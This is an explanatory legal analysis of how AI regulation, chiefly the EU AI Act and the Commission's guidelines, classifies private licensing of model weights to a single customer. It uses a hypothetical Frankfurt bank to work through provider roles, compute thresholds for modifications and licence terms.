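# Whether AI regulation treats private licensing of model weights as release or deployment

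## What is private weight licensing, and why does its legal label matter?

Private weight licensing means giving a copy of an AI model's weights to one customer or a few named ones, under a contract that gives nobody else a right to them. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine a model's outputs. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run or alter the model without its developer's involvement.

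Copyright may not protect model weights. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source software projects, compares a weight file in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* to "a stream of data with a bunch of commas in it". Copyright protects creative works, and Dolan sees none in such a file. This is one legal opinion, not a court ruling. If he is right, a developer who licenses weights privately depends mostly on the contract, and perhaps on trade secret law, to keep the customer from passing them on. The contract binds the customer who signed it but gives the developer much less protection against a stranger who obtains the file.

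Private weight licensing appeals mostly to organisations that are not allowed to, or prefer not to, send their data to outside computers. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) lists finance, healthcare, government and regulated research. These customers want to run a strong model on their own premises, and developers of such models often want to sell to them without making the model public.

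### Four ways a model reaches its users

A developer can keep a model for internal use, so that only its own staff and software run it. The company may still use it extensively.

A developer can offer hosted access. The customer sends a question through a website or programming interface, the model runs on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the customer receives only the answer. Most people who have used a chatbot have used one this way.

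It can hand over a private copy of the weights, which is the subject here.

A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download. This is public release, and the result is called an open-weight model. Using open-weight models is now very common. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites figures from the software company Vercel showing that these models grew from 7% of traffic on its gateway in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The largest have nearly three trillion parameters.

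Private licensing differs from public release in who can get the weights. Published weights normally come with a licence too. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, restricts commercial use above certain user numbers and forbids using Llama to train competitors, according to TechTarget.

The newest official vocabulary doesn't help much either. In June 2026 the G7 digital ministers proposed four tiers to replace the simple split between open and closed models. In a May 2026 survey of 68 models, Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk classed 28 as closed, 20 as "Open Weights AI", 20 as "Weights Available AI", and none in the two more demanding tiers. All four tiers grade what the public receives, so a model whose weights were held by one bank would presumably count as closed, just like a model whose developer never shared its weights.

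### What the deals look like

Private licences come in three main forms. The parties' announcements are vague about who holds the weights and who can access them, which are the most important details here.

The first form is hosting by a cloud partner. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS says it operates Bedrock's inference stack, the systems that run the models and produce answers. So when a customer uses Anthropic's model Claude through Bedrock, AWS runs it. AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS, which uses the same account and bill but is run by Anthropic. According to OpenAI (2026), its models have also been on Bedrock, for a little under six months as of the start of December. In all these cases, the end customer has only hosted access, and any private licence would be between the developer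 and the cloud company.

Some enterprises license a copy of a model to run on their own servers. The French developer Mistral AI has built much of its business with banks on this arrangement. On 1 December 2025, HSBC (2025) announced a multi-year agreement for access to Mistral's commercial models, including future ones. The bank will use self-hosted models that run on its internal systems. HSBC's announcement does not mention weights, but a model cannot run on a bank's own systems without them, so the bank must hold a copy. It is unclear how private that copy is, because Mistral also publishes the weights of some of its models and HSBC did not list the ones it was getting.

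BNP Paribas (2026) has taken a similar arrangement further. A 2024 contract brought Mistral's models into the bank's internal infrastructure, and the two companies renewed the partnership for three years in May 2026. The work includes on-premises tools for checking customers' identities, where the data are especially sensitive, and a virtual assistant at Hello bank!, one of the group's brands. The assistant has been available to more than a million clients since January 2026. BNP Paribas does not specify whether it runs on the copy inside the bank. If it does, a model licensed privately to one company is answering questions from the public, which most people would not expect from the word "private".

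Other vendors put the model in the customer's building but run it themselves. On 2 December 2026 AWS began offering Claude in its AI Factories, clusters of AWS machines in the customer's data centre. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) names the bank Akbank and the oil company Petrobras among the interested organisations. The customer supplies floor space and electricity, and AWS installs and operates everything else. Business Quarter reports that OpenAI's models are coming to the same product. It also reports that prompts and answers stay on site, though the machines remain linked to an AWS region for management.

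Google has sold an equivalent for its Gemini models since August 2025, when SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported the general launch of the version for isolated sites. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two variants. In one, Google manages the software on hardware at the customer's site. The other is "air-gapped" (cut off from outside networks) and runs on machines that Google supplies. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*, the air-gapped variant never needs a connection to Google or the internet, and even billing happens inside the isolated environment.

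The weights of a Gemini model can sit on a customer's premises, on machines with no connection to Google, but that does not mean the customer can read them. Gemini on these machines can use confidential computing, a hardware feature that protects data even while the chip is processing it. The chipmaker NVIDIA says this keeps the customer's prompts hidden and lets the model's owner guard against unauthorised access or tampering. A product announcement cannot establish how well this protection would hold against a determined customer with physical possession of the machine. Still, a bank running Gemini this way has quite different access to the weights from a bank running a Mistral model on its own servers, though both setups would be sold as "on-premises".

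The third form is the isolated government installation. The best-known case is at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced an agreement, with Microsoft as a partner, to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. By late August, OpenAI models were running there and Venado had moved to a classified network. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory, describes Venado as a resource that researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share (NNSA, 2025). This copy of the weights is therefore on a government machine, on a network that OpenAI cannot simply log in to. OpenAI kept a role, promising a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its own researchers with security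 clearances. Neither party stated who at the laboratory, if anyone, can read or copy the weights.

Of these, the Mistral deals come closest to private weight licensing in the plain sense, where the customer has the model and runs it. The AWS and Google products are better described as hosted access on the customer's premises. Los Alamos falls somewhere between, but there is too little public information to place it exactly.

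### One customer, one full copy

In some respects a private licence resembles an ordinary service contract. The developer knows who the customer is, the two sides negotiate terms, the customer pays, and the developer can sue if the customer breaks the terms. Strangers cannot download the weights, so a regulator worried about criminals obtaining a dangerous model has far less reason to worry about a licence to a supervised bank than about a public download page.

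In other respects, private licensing resembles publication. The bank has the whole model and can run it offline, train it further on its own data, and make more copies. The developer can no longer monitor how the model is used or withdraw it, as it could with hosted access. The contract may forbid some of what the bank can do, but it only provides for penalties after a breach and doesn't prevent anyone from copying a file. If the bank's security fails, the weights may end up on the open internet even though the developer never decided to publish them.

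People concerned with openness mostly ask how many people can get a model, while those concerned with control mostly ask whether the developer can still control it. The two questions lead to the same classification for hosted access and for public release, so nobody needs to choose between them. They lead to different classifications for a privately licensed copy, because very few recipients get the weights but the developer keeps very little control over them. A rule written with only hosted access and public release in mind could therefore be read as treating private licensing as either deployment or release.

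### Trigger words

AI laws mostly impose duties on a person for doing a certain act, rather than on a model for existing. The statute names that act and usually defines it, and lawyers call this a trigger. Whether the duties apply depends on whether what the developer did falls within the definition, not on how closely it resembles the act the legislators had in mind. The trigger often fixes the timing as well, because a duty may fall due "before" or "when" the act takes place.

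The triggers relevant to a private licence differ between laws. The central phrase in the EU's AI Act is "placing on the market", which means first making a model or system available on the Union market. The frontier AI laws of California and New York, which cover developers of the most compute-intensive models, use the term "deploy", which means to make a model available to a third party for uses that the laws list. A few other laws apply only when a model is available to the public.

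AI laws seldom define "release." Journalists and developers use the word for any model launch, whether a public download or a new chatbot. Deciding whether giving weights to a single bank is a release therefore doesn't settle whether the developer owes anyone a report. Under the two state laws, for instance, a developer must publish a transparency report, a document about a new model, before or when it deploys that model. The developer's duty then depends on whether giving the weights to the bank meets the legal definition of deploying.

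Companies also use the words that trigger legal duties in their ordinary senses. When OpenAI wrote that it would "deploy" a model on Venado, it meant that it would install one. Amazon uses the same verb for setting up racks of machines in a customer's data centre. The legal meaning also varies. Under the state laws, a developer deploys a model by supplying it to someone else. Under the EU AI Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its professional work, which in a private licence is much more likely to be the customer. A contract that makes "the deployer" responsible for compliance without saying under which law could therefore lead to a dispute over which party is meant.

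### The Frankfurt bank

In a hypothetical example, a developer has trained a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, using 2×10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). These are the individual calculations a computer does in training, and legislators use the total as a rough indicator of how capable and how risky a model may be. The developer has not published the weights. It licenses them only to a bank in Frankfurt and delivers a full copy, which the bank runs on its own servers, as HSBC does with Mistral's models. The contract forbids the bank to pass the weights to anyone else. The bank also has offices in New York and San Francisco.

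The model was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and the state laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The model exceeds both thresholds, so the dispute is over how the law classifies its transfer. New York and California law are relevant because of the two American offices, and EU law because of the delivery to Frankfurt.

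## Does the EU AI Act treat a licence to one customer as placing on the market?

A licence to one customer counts as placing a model on the market if nobody in the EU had the model before. The Act's definitions don't mention a public offer or a minimum number of customers, and the European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, interprets them as requiring neither. The Frankfurt developer therefore places its model on the market by supplying the bank. Some opposing arguments have a little force on test copies, transfers inside a corporate group and the exact date of placing on the market, but none would help much with an ordinary commercial licence.

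### The wording

The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on "providers". A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the Union market under its own name, and under Article 2 it doesn't matter where the company is based. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current text of the two definitions that matter most. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as "the first making available" of a model on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying a model "for distribution or use" on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment.

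"Distribution or use" covers two kinds of recipient. A cloud company that receives weights in order to sell access to the model gets them for distribution. A bank that will only run the model on its own servers gets them for use, which is enough under the definition. The Frankfurt contract forbids the bank to pass the weights on, but this doesn't change the classification because the bank still uses the model.

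Payment makes no difference either. If the developer lends the bank a free copy for three months, hoping to sell it a licence afterwards, that is still supply in the course of a commercial activity.

The definitions in Article 3 set no minimum number of customers, although the Act uses a customer threshold elsewhere. Under one of the Annex XIII criteria for designating a model as carrying systemic risk, the Commission presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access.

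Recital 97 supports this reading. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They can't create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 97 lists software libraries, programming interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies as ways to place a model on the market. A physical copy, such as a drive full of weights, normally goes to one recipient, which suggests that a model doesn't have to be offered to the public to count as placed on the market.

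The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that simplified parts of the Act, did not change the definitions of "provider", "placing on the market" and "making available on the market", or the research exclusions in Article 2. It changed one definition in Article 3 ("safety component") and added two that concern company size. Recital 12 of the regulation suggests that providers who retain "effective control" of an AI system, for instance through a web interface, could follow up reports of misuse. But that passage concerns safeguards against AI-generated intimate images, and legislators did not add the idea of control to the definition of supply.

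### The Commission's examples

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the obligations began to apply. The official page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), offers the text in all 24 official EU languages.

Paragraph 53 gives nine examples of placing a model on the market. Most involve channels such as a programming interface, a public repository, a chatbot on a website or a phone app. Two fit a private licence. In one, a developer first makes a model available in the Union as a physical copy, and in the other, it does so by copying the model onto "a customer's own infrastructure". The Commission refers to a single customer in the second example and does not require that there be others.

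Paragraph 57, on models that another company builds into its own product, also uses the singular. The Commission considers a model to be on the market, and its developer to be the provider, once the developer first makes it available to "a downstream actor" on the Union market. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines is worded even more loosely, adding "or other means" after the usual channels.

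The Commission's list of ways to place a model on the market includes access through an interface, access through a cloud service and a copy on the customer's own servers, so it hardly matters here whether a customer with an on-premises product can read the weights.

The Commission states in paragraph 9 of the guidelines that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it will base its enforcement on them, and nobody else enforces this part of the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that disagrees with the guidelines about private licences would probably end up defending its view in court with a fine at stake. The Commission also says it will assess each case individually and may amend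 or withdraw the guidelines.

One of the nine examples is hard to reconcile with the Act, because it involves no supply of the model to anyone. The Commission considers a model to be on the market when a company uses it in internal processes, if those processes are essential for a product or service it provides to others or affect the rights of people in the Union. If the Court ever shortens the list, this example seems the most likely to be removed. Copying weights to a customer is supply in the plain sense of the word and would still qualify under a much stricter reading.

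### Supply, offers and agreements

For the general meaning of these terms, the Commission refers readers to its *Blue Guide* (2022), a handbook on EU product law. The AI Act takes much of its vocabulary from that body of law, which covers goods such as lifts, machinery and radio equipment. The handbook is not binding either. The law firm Noerr's commentary on it, *Blue Guide*, calls it the best-known interpretation aid in its field, but mainly praises how clearly it arranges the material for non-lawyers.

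According to the European Commission's handbook, making a product available requires an offer or agreement between at least two people or companies to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in a finished product. The offer or agreement can be written or verbal, and no physical handover is needed. A loan, lease or gift counts as well as a sale. The rule applies to each individual product, whether the manufacturer made one unit or a series.

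The Frankfurt licence meets every part of this. Two companies have a written agreement, the model is finished, and the bank takes possession of a copy.

A footnote excludes intellectual property rights from the rights whose transfer counts, so a developer might argue that it only licensed its intellectual property and never transferred a product. That could work for a bare permission, for example to use a patented training method. It is unconvincing when the bank has received the file, because transferring possession alone is enough. If Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation is right that copyright doesn't protect weights, the file may also contain little intellectual property to license.

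Under the handbook, an agreement signed before the manufacturer has finished the product doesn't place that product on the market. HSBC's December 2025 contract covers Mistral's future models. On this approach, signing it could not have placed on the market any model that Mistral had not yet trained.

A finished model may be placed on the market earlier than its developer expects. The Commission does not require physical handover, so signing the contract could be enough. For online and other distance sales from outside the EU, it treats an existing product that is ready to ship as placed on the market when the order is confirmed. The Commission also treats some offers as supply, including an invitation to purchase an existing product. It is unclear whether it would go that far with AI models, because its examples for models all involve one that has actually become available to somebody. Since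 the Frankfurt developer has finished training, it would still be prudent to have its paperwork in order before signing, whenever the files are due to arrive.

### Arguments that a private licence falls outside

The European Commission's handbook weighs against an argument a developer could make, that a model supplied under a single negotiated contract never reached a market because the word ordinarily implies more than one buyer. The handbook covers individually made products, and it states that a manufacturer's first supply to a distributor or an end user is "always labelled in legal terms" as placing on the market.

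The remaining argument is that a licence to one customer is not a "commercial activity". The Commission judges this by how regular the supplies are, what the product is like and what the supplier intends, and it says that occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists should normally not count. This argument might work for a university that once gave a model to a partner institution, but not for a company selling a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP to a bank.

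A more technical argument comes from Article 3(11), which defines "putting into service". The term covers the supply of an AI system for first use directly to the deployer, the organisation that will use it. That sounds much like a private licence, but the definition applies only to AI systems, and the weights alone are a model. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, following recital 97, that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. One could infer that legislators gave direct supply to a single user its own term and chose not to apply it to models.

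The inference is weak because "making available" already includes supply for use, and a supplier can put a system into service and place it on the market in the same transaction. The separate term "putting into service" is needed mainly for products that never change hands, such as a system a company builds for its own use. The Commission's example of a copy on a customer's own infrastructure would also make little sense if the Act did not cover direct supply of a model to its user.

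Transfers within a corporate group are less clear. The Commission's handbook requires two legal persons, and a parent company and its subsidiary count as two. A developer that gives weights to its own subsidiary in Dublin would therefore seem to be supplying them, at least if the two have an agreement. Sending them to a branch is different, because a branch is part of the same company. The handbook also excludes products manufactured for one's own use, unless the relevant law covers own use. But Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022), a law firm's review of the latest edition, points out an apparent contradiction. The edition keeps this older exclusion, while one of its new examples suggests that a manufacturer places a product on the market by supplying it to its own employees.

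None of this helps the Frankfurt developer, which has no corporate tie to the bank. It could matter for a developer that licenses the weights to a company it owns jointly with a customer. The joint company would be a separate legal person, so the developer would probably be placing the model on the market even though it owned part of that company.

### Research, prototypes and internal use

The Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excepts models in research, development or prototyping.

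The research exemption in Article 2(6) depends on why the developer built the model as well as on what the customer does with it. If a developer built a general-purpose model for general sale, the model was not developed specifically for research, even if a pharmaceutical company licenses it purely for its laboratory. The case for exempting a model would be much better if the developer trained it only for scientific work and gave it to one research institute.

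Article 2(8) and the prototyping exception stop applying once the developer places the model on the market. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes recital 97, under which the exception does not affect the duty to comply when a model is placed on the market after prototyping. A developer therefore can't rely on the exception after licensing a model to a bank for everyday work.

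A pilot is the realistic borderline case. Suppose the bank receives an early version and helps the developer find faults before the model is finished. The Commission's handbook does not count the transfer of pre-production units for testing or validation as placing on the market, so the developer would have a reasonable argument that the pilot does not count either. The argument is weaker if the model is already finished and the bank is only trying it out to decide whether to buy. It is weaker still if the bank tries the model on real customers, because Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

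Under Recital 97, the duties for models should also not apply when a company uses "an own model" for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for a product or service it provides to others and do not affect people's rights. This exception does not cover the developer's licence to the bank, even if the bank uses the model only internally, because the model is not the bank's own and the developer has supplied it to another company.

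Even if the bank's use decided the question, many banking uses would not qualify for the exception. A model that helps decide who gets a loan affects applicants' rights, and an assistant like the one BNP Paribas runs at Hello bank! is a service to outsiders. The exception is useful to a developer that keeps its model in-house and uses it for tasks such as drafting its own memos.

### When the bank is not the first customer

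Placing on the market is the first making available, so it can happen only once for the same model. In the Frankfurt example, the bank is the first recipient, so the licence places the model on the market. Many developers will have sold the model through a programming interface before they license a copy to anyone. They placed it on the market when they opened the interface to customers in the Union, and a later licence makes it available again.

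This depends on treating the model, rather than each copy of it, as the thing placed on the market. According to the European Commission's handbook, ordinary product law applies the concept to each individual product and not to a type, so every new washing machine is placed on the market separately, even if the manufacturer has sold the same design for years. Applied literally to weights, that rule would make every licensed copy a separate placing on the market.

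The European Commission's guidelines for AI models, by contrast, refer to a model first becoming available and treat it as one model throughout its development, availability and use. Further development by the provider or on its behalf counts as part of the same model, even after launch. If the Frankfurt developer fine-tunes a special version for the bank, or compresses the weights to fit the bank's machines, the Commission would not regard the result as a new model. Different rules apply if the bank makes the changes itself, which raises the question of who then counts as the provider.

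The choice between copy and model affects compliance deadlines. Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For example, a developer might have opened an interface to its model in early 2025 and licensed the weights to a bank in December 2026. If the model counts, the later deadline still covers the licence, but if each copy counts, the developer had to comply before it supplied the bank. The Commission's approach suggests that the later deadline applies, since Article 111(3) refers to models and the guidelines apply the deadline to such models throughout their lifecycle. The Frankfurt developer gets no extra time either way, because its model had no earlier customer.

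A provider keeps its duties even if a licence isn't a new placing on the market. The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, the main run that gives the model its general abilities. Under paragraph 24 of the guidelines, the provider must keep its technical documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy throughout the lifecycle. For a model with systemic risk, it must also assess and reduce the risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and "before key decisions". Giving a customer a full copy of the weights of a model previously available only through an interface seems clearly to be a key decision, because the developer gives up control of that copy.

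## Who is the provider once the customer holds the weights?

The developer normally remains the provider of the model after delivering the weights, and the bank becomes the provider of any AI system it builds around them. The bank becomes a model provider only if it changes the model a great deal, or if it commissioned the model and then put it on the market. How large the change must be can depend on whether the developer has told the bank how much compute went into training.

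### Models have providers but no deployers

The AI Act assigns separate roles for models and for the systems built on them. A system can have a provider, a deployer, an importer and a distributor. A general-purpose model has only a provider and, if that provider is outside the EU, the representative it must appoint. Article 2 covers providers of both systems and models but only "deployers of AI systems" (Emerging Technology Observatory copy). The definition of a distributor likewise covers only those who make a system available (Mishcon de Reya copy).

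The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that the rules on general-purpose models "only regulate the 'provider'". In its example, an employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already available in the Union isn't the model's provider and doesn't have to check that the model complies with the Act.

The Frankfurt bank's position with respect to the model is much the same as that employer's, even though the bank has the whole file and the employer has only access. If the bank stored the weights and never ran them, it would apparently have no role under the Act. But a bank can do little with the weights alone, so it will soon acquire a role at the system level.

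### Running, selling and rebranding

Suppose the bank connects the model to a chat window and a document archive for its own staff. The developer remains the provider of the model, but under paragraph 57 of the European Commission's guidelines, the bank "may be the provider of the system" because it integrated the model and put the result into service for its own use. The bank is also the system's deployer, since its staff use it under the bank's authority.

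These roles bring few duties for an ordinary staff assistant, but many more if the bank uses the tool for something the Act treats as high-risk, such as recruitment. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 would classify a tool that filters job candidates as high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision. The bank's duties would then include a conformity assessment, a quality management system and an entry in the EU database. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027.

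If the bank sells its assistant to smaller banks, it places a system on the market and its customers become deployers. The licence forbids the bank from passing on the weights, so it would have to host the assistant itself. The developer remains the model's provider. In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS considers a similar case, in which a company builds a customer chatbot on somebody else's model, fine-tunes it modestly and sells it under its own brand. CMS concludes that this company is only a system provider.

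The brand matters for the chatbot because a system's provider is whoever places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. It matters less for the model, because a model's provider must have developed the model or had it developed. The bank did neither, so renaming the assistant doesn't make the bank the model's provider.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, makes an exception for a licensee that modifies a model and then markets the modified version under its own name. Orrick suggests stating in the licence that the licensee becomes the provider in that case. Such a clause would help settle who pays for compliance, but it wouldn't bind the Commission.

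Article 25 of the Act sets rules for when responsibility changes hands, but they concern high-risk systems and are easy to misapply to a weight licence. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the current consolidated text, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Before the guidelines came out, the law firm Freshfields observed that the rule on substantial modification doesn't apply directly to general-purpose models.

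If the developer delivers only weights, these rules barely apply at first, because no system exists until the bank builds one. They matter more if the developer also delivers a finished chat system and the bank starts using it to rank job applicants. The bank then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the developer stops being the provider of that system. The developer must still help the bank, and since the Omnibus this includes handing over sufficient technical documentation, informing the bank of known limitations and failure modes, and giving it technical access for testing.

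The developer avoids this duty to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. It has another reason to write that into the contract and the manual because, under the draft guidance as Mayer Brown describes it, a provider that presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't exclude high-risk uses counts as having supplied a high-risk system itself.

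Paragraph 4 of Article 25 does apply to a bare weight licence. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model used in it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs. The exemption for free and open-source components doesn't extend to general-purpose models, and the opt-out just described doesn't apply to paragraph 4. So if the Frankfurt bank builds a high-risk tool on the model, a licence that covers only price and confidentiality won't be enough.

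### The one-third rule

Recital 97 acknowledges that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify how much change this takes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier (someone other than the original provider who isn't acting on its behalf) becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

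The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. A company could exceed a fixed threshold by training a large model on additional data, when training a small model on the same data would fall far below it.

If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP.

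The Frankfurt model took 2×10^26 FLOP to train, so a bank that knows this figure becomes the provider of a modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of that compute, or about 6.7×10^25 FLOP. If the bank uses 5×10^24 FLOP to fine-tune the model on years of its own documents, that is 2.5% of the original compute, and the bank isn't a provider of the modified model. If the bank doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and the same fine-tuning exceeds it by about half, which makes the bank a provider.

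| Compute used by the bank | Original figure known or estimable (threshold 6.7×10^25) | Neither (threshold 3.3×10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5×10^24 FLOP | Not a provider | Provider |
| 7×10^25 FLOP | Provider | Provider |

These are very large amounts of computation for a bank. In one worked example, the Commission assumes NVIDIA H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that rate on average. On those assumptions, 1,000 chips would take nearly four months to perform 5×10^24 FLOP and more than four years to perform 6.7×10^25. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and calls the criterion mainly forward-looking. Its General FAQ describes modifiers becoming providers in "exceptional circumstances".

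Still, a bank might reach the lower threshold without noticing. Orrick points out that the guidelines don't settle whether compute from successive modifications is added together. Five runs of 10^24 FLOP over two years would each stay below 3.3×10^24, but together they would exceed it. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total of the compute they use.

For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts cumulative compute, including compute spent generating private synthetic training data. If the bank has a model write 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes compute spent evaluating the model.

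### What the licence should disclose

The Act gives the bank no right to the compute figure that determines whether it is a provider. The Commission's General FAQ includes a model's computational resources in the technical documentation for authorities, but doesn't list them among the items for companies that build on the model.

The bank may be able to estimate the figure, and having the weights helps. For some large dense language models, in which every parameter takes part in each calculation, the Commission offers the formula C ≈ 6·P·D, where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads). The bank can count P in the weights file, which a customer with hosted access usually can't do, but it can't get D from the file.

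The bank could estimate a range for the model's training compute. The text models in the Commission's worked examples were small and trained on 3.3 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. If the Frankfurt model had a trillion parameters, that range would give 2×10^25 to 2.2×10^26 FLOP. Even the lower end would put the one-third threshold at 6.6×10^24, just above what the bank used. That is a thin margin for a legal conclusion, especially as the Commission lets providers' own estimates be off by 30% and the formula leaves out synthetic data. Being able to make this calculation would also make it harder for the bank to argue that it can't estimate the figure at all.

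A disclosure clause is much simpler, and it doesn't need to state the exact training compute, which the developer may regard as a trade secret. The bank used 5×10^24 FLOP, so it only needs to know that the original training used at least three times as much, or 1.5×10^25. A warranty that training took more than 10^26 FLOP would put the threshold above 3.3×10^25, well above what the bank used. A statement that the model "has systemic risk" wouldn't help, because the fallback is already based on that assumption.

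If the model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, not knowing the training compute can only lower the bank's threshold, so the bank would want the figure. The developer may be better off withholding it, because the bank would then be responsible for more of its own modifications. A bank that plans substantial fine-tuning should therefore ask for the figure before it signs the license.

### Duties that come with the role

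If the bank does become a provider, it has to document only the changes it made, apply a copyright policy to the new training data and publish a summary of that data. It doesn't have to reconstruct the developer's records for the original model.

The duties for systemic risk are heavier. If a modifier becomes the provider of a changed version of a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version also has systemic risk. The bank must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold, which may be before the fine-tuning run ends, and must report the compute to two significant figures. It must also evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The Commission explicitly limits the duties on documentation, copyright and the data summary to the modification, but not the duties for systemic risk, so the bank would probably have to assess the whole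 modified model.

The bank can contest the classification, perhaps by arguing that a model tuned for banking no longer matches the most advanced models, but it would have to supply the evidence. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument.

The Commission moves these duties to the modifier because, it says, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. The Frankfurt developer would then need to consider in its risk assessment what the bank is likely to do with a copy it can retrain.

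### Small changes

Neither the Act nor the guidelines assign responsibility for a modification that falls below the threshold. Orrick reads this as leaving the original provider responsible for someone else's change. Otherwise nobody would update the documentation, even though fine-tuning on new data can give a model new biases and risks. Orrick's reading is plausible, but it would make the developer answerable for a version of the model that it may never have seen, and the Act doesn't oblige the bank to report back.

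Orrick recommends dealing with this in the licence. The developer can require the bank to document any fine-tuning and report it promptly, reserve a right to audit, and restrict the kinds of modification allowed. It can also ask the bank to pay for updating the paperwork and to indemnify the developer for fines caused by the bank's breaches.

Compute is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* objects that the one-third figure is hard for downstream companies to measure, and that modifications needing little compute can still significantly affect a model and its risks. A short fine-tuning run could, for example, remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests. The guidelines leave room for such cases because the test is a significant change, and the one-third figure only indicates one. The Commission's General FAQ is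 worded as if the figure were the test. A bank that removed a model's safeguards with little compute could therefore still count as the new provider, but the Commission would have to argue that the change was significant without relying on the one-third figure.

### Who made the change

These rules apply only if the bank, not the developer, modified the model. In footnote 12 of the guidelines, the European Commission says that who modified the model needs to be assessed case by case, and that who controls the weights may be an important factor. It mentions fine-tuning through a programming interface, where the customer supplies the data but the developer keeps the weights.

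Under the footnote, a modification made under an ordinary private licence seems to be the bank's, because the bank has the file and does the training on its own machines. Products that keep the weights sealed on the customer's premises, such as Gemini on Google's isolated hardware, are more like access through an interface. A customer that tunes a model on such a machine may not control the weights, so the modification could count as the vendor's.

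The developer may also send engineers to fine-tune the copy inside the bank. The bank controls the weights, which suggests that the bank is making the modification. But the Commission treats further development by the original provider as part of the same model, which suggests that the developer is making it. The contract could at least record whose instructions the engineers follow.

### Models built to order

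The bank might instead commission a model from scratch. Under paragraph 51 of the guidelines, a company that has a model developed on its behalf and places it on the market is the provider, not the firm that trained it. If several banks commission a model together, the provider is usually the group's coordinator, or perhaps the group itself. The Commission adds in its answers to common questions that the contract can be one factor in deciding under whose authority a model was trained.

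The example assumes that the client places the model on the market. A bank that builds its commissioned model into a chatbot for customers clearly does so. Under the Commission's view of internal use, a bank that uses its commissioned model to help decide loan applications does so too.

It is much less clear who the provider is if the bank only uses the model to draft internal memos. The developer could be, because it copied the model onto a customer's own infrastructure, which is one of the Commission's examples of placing on the market. But if that delivery always counted, the developer would seem to be a provider of every commissioned model it delivered, which fits badly with paragraph 51.

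The bank could also be the provider, and the main text on its position is recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* gives in full. Under the recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The exception for purely internal processes would seem to cover the memos, but models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A commissioned model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP would be presumed to have systemic risk.

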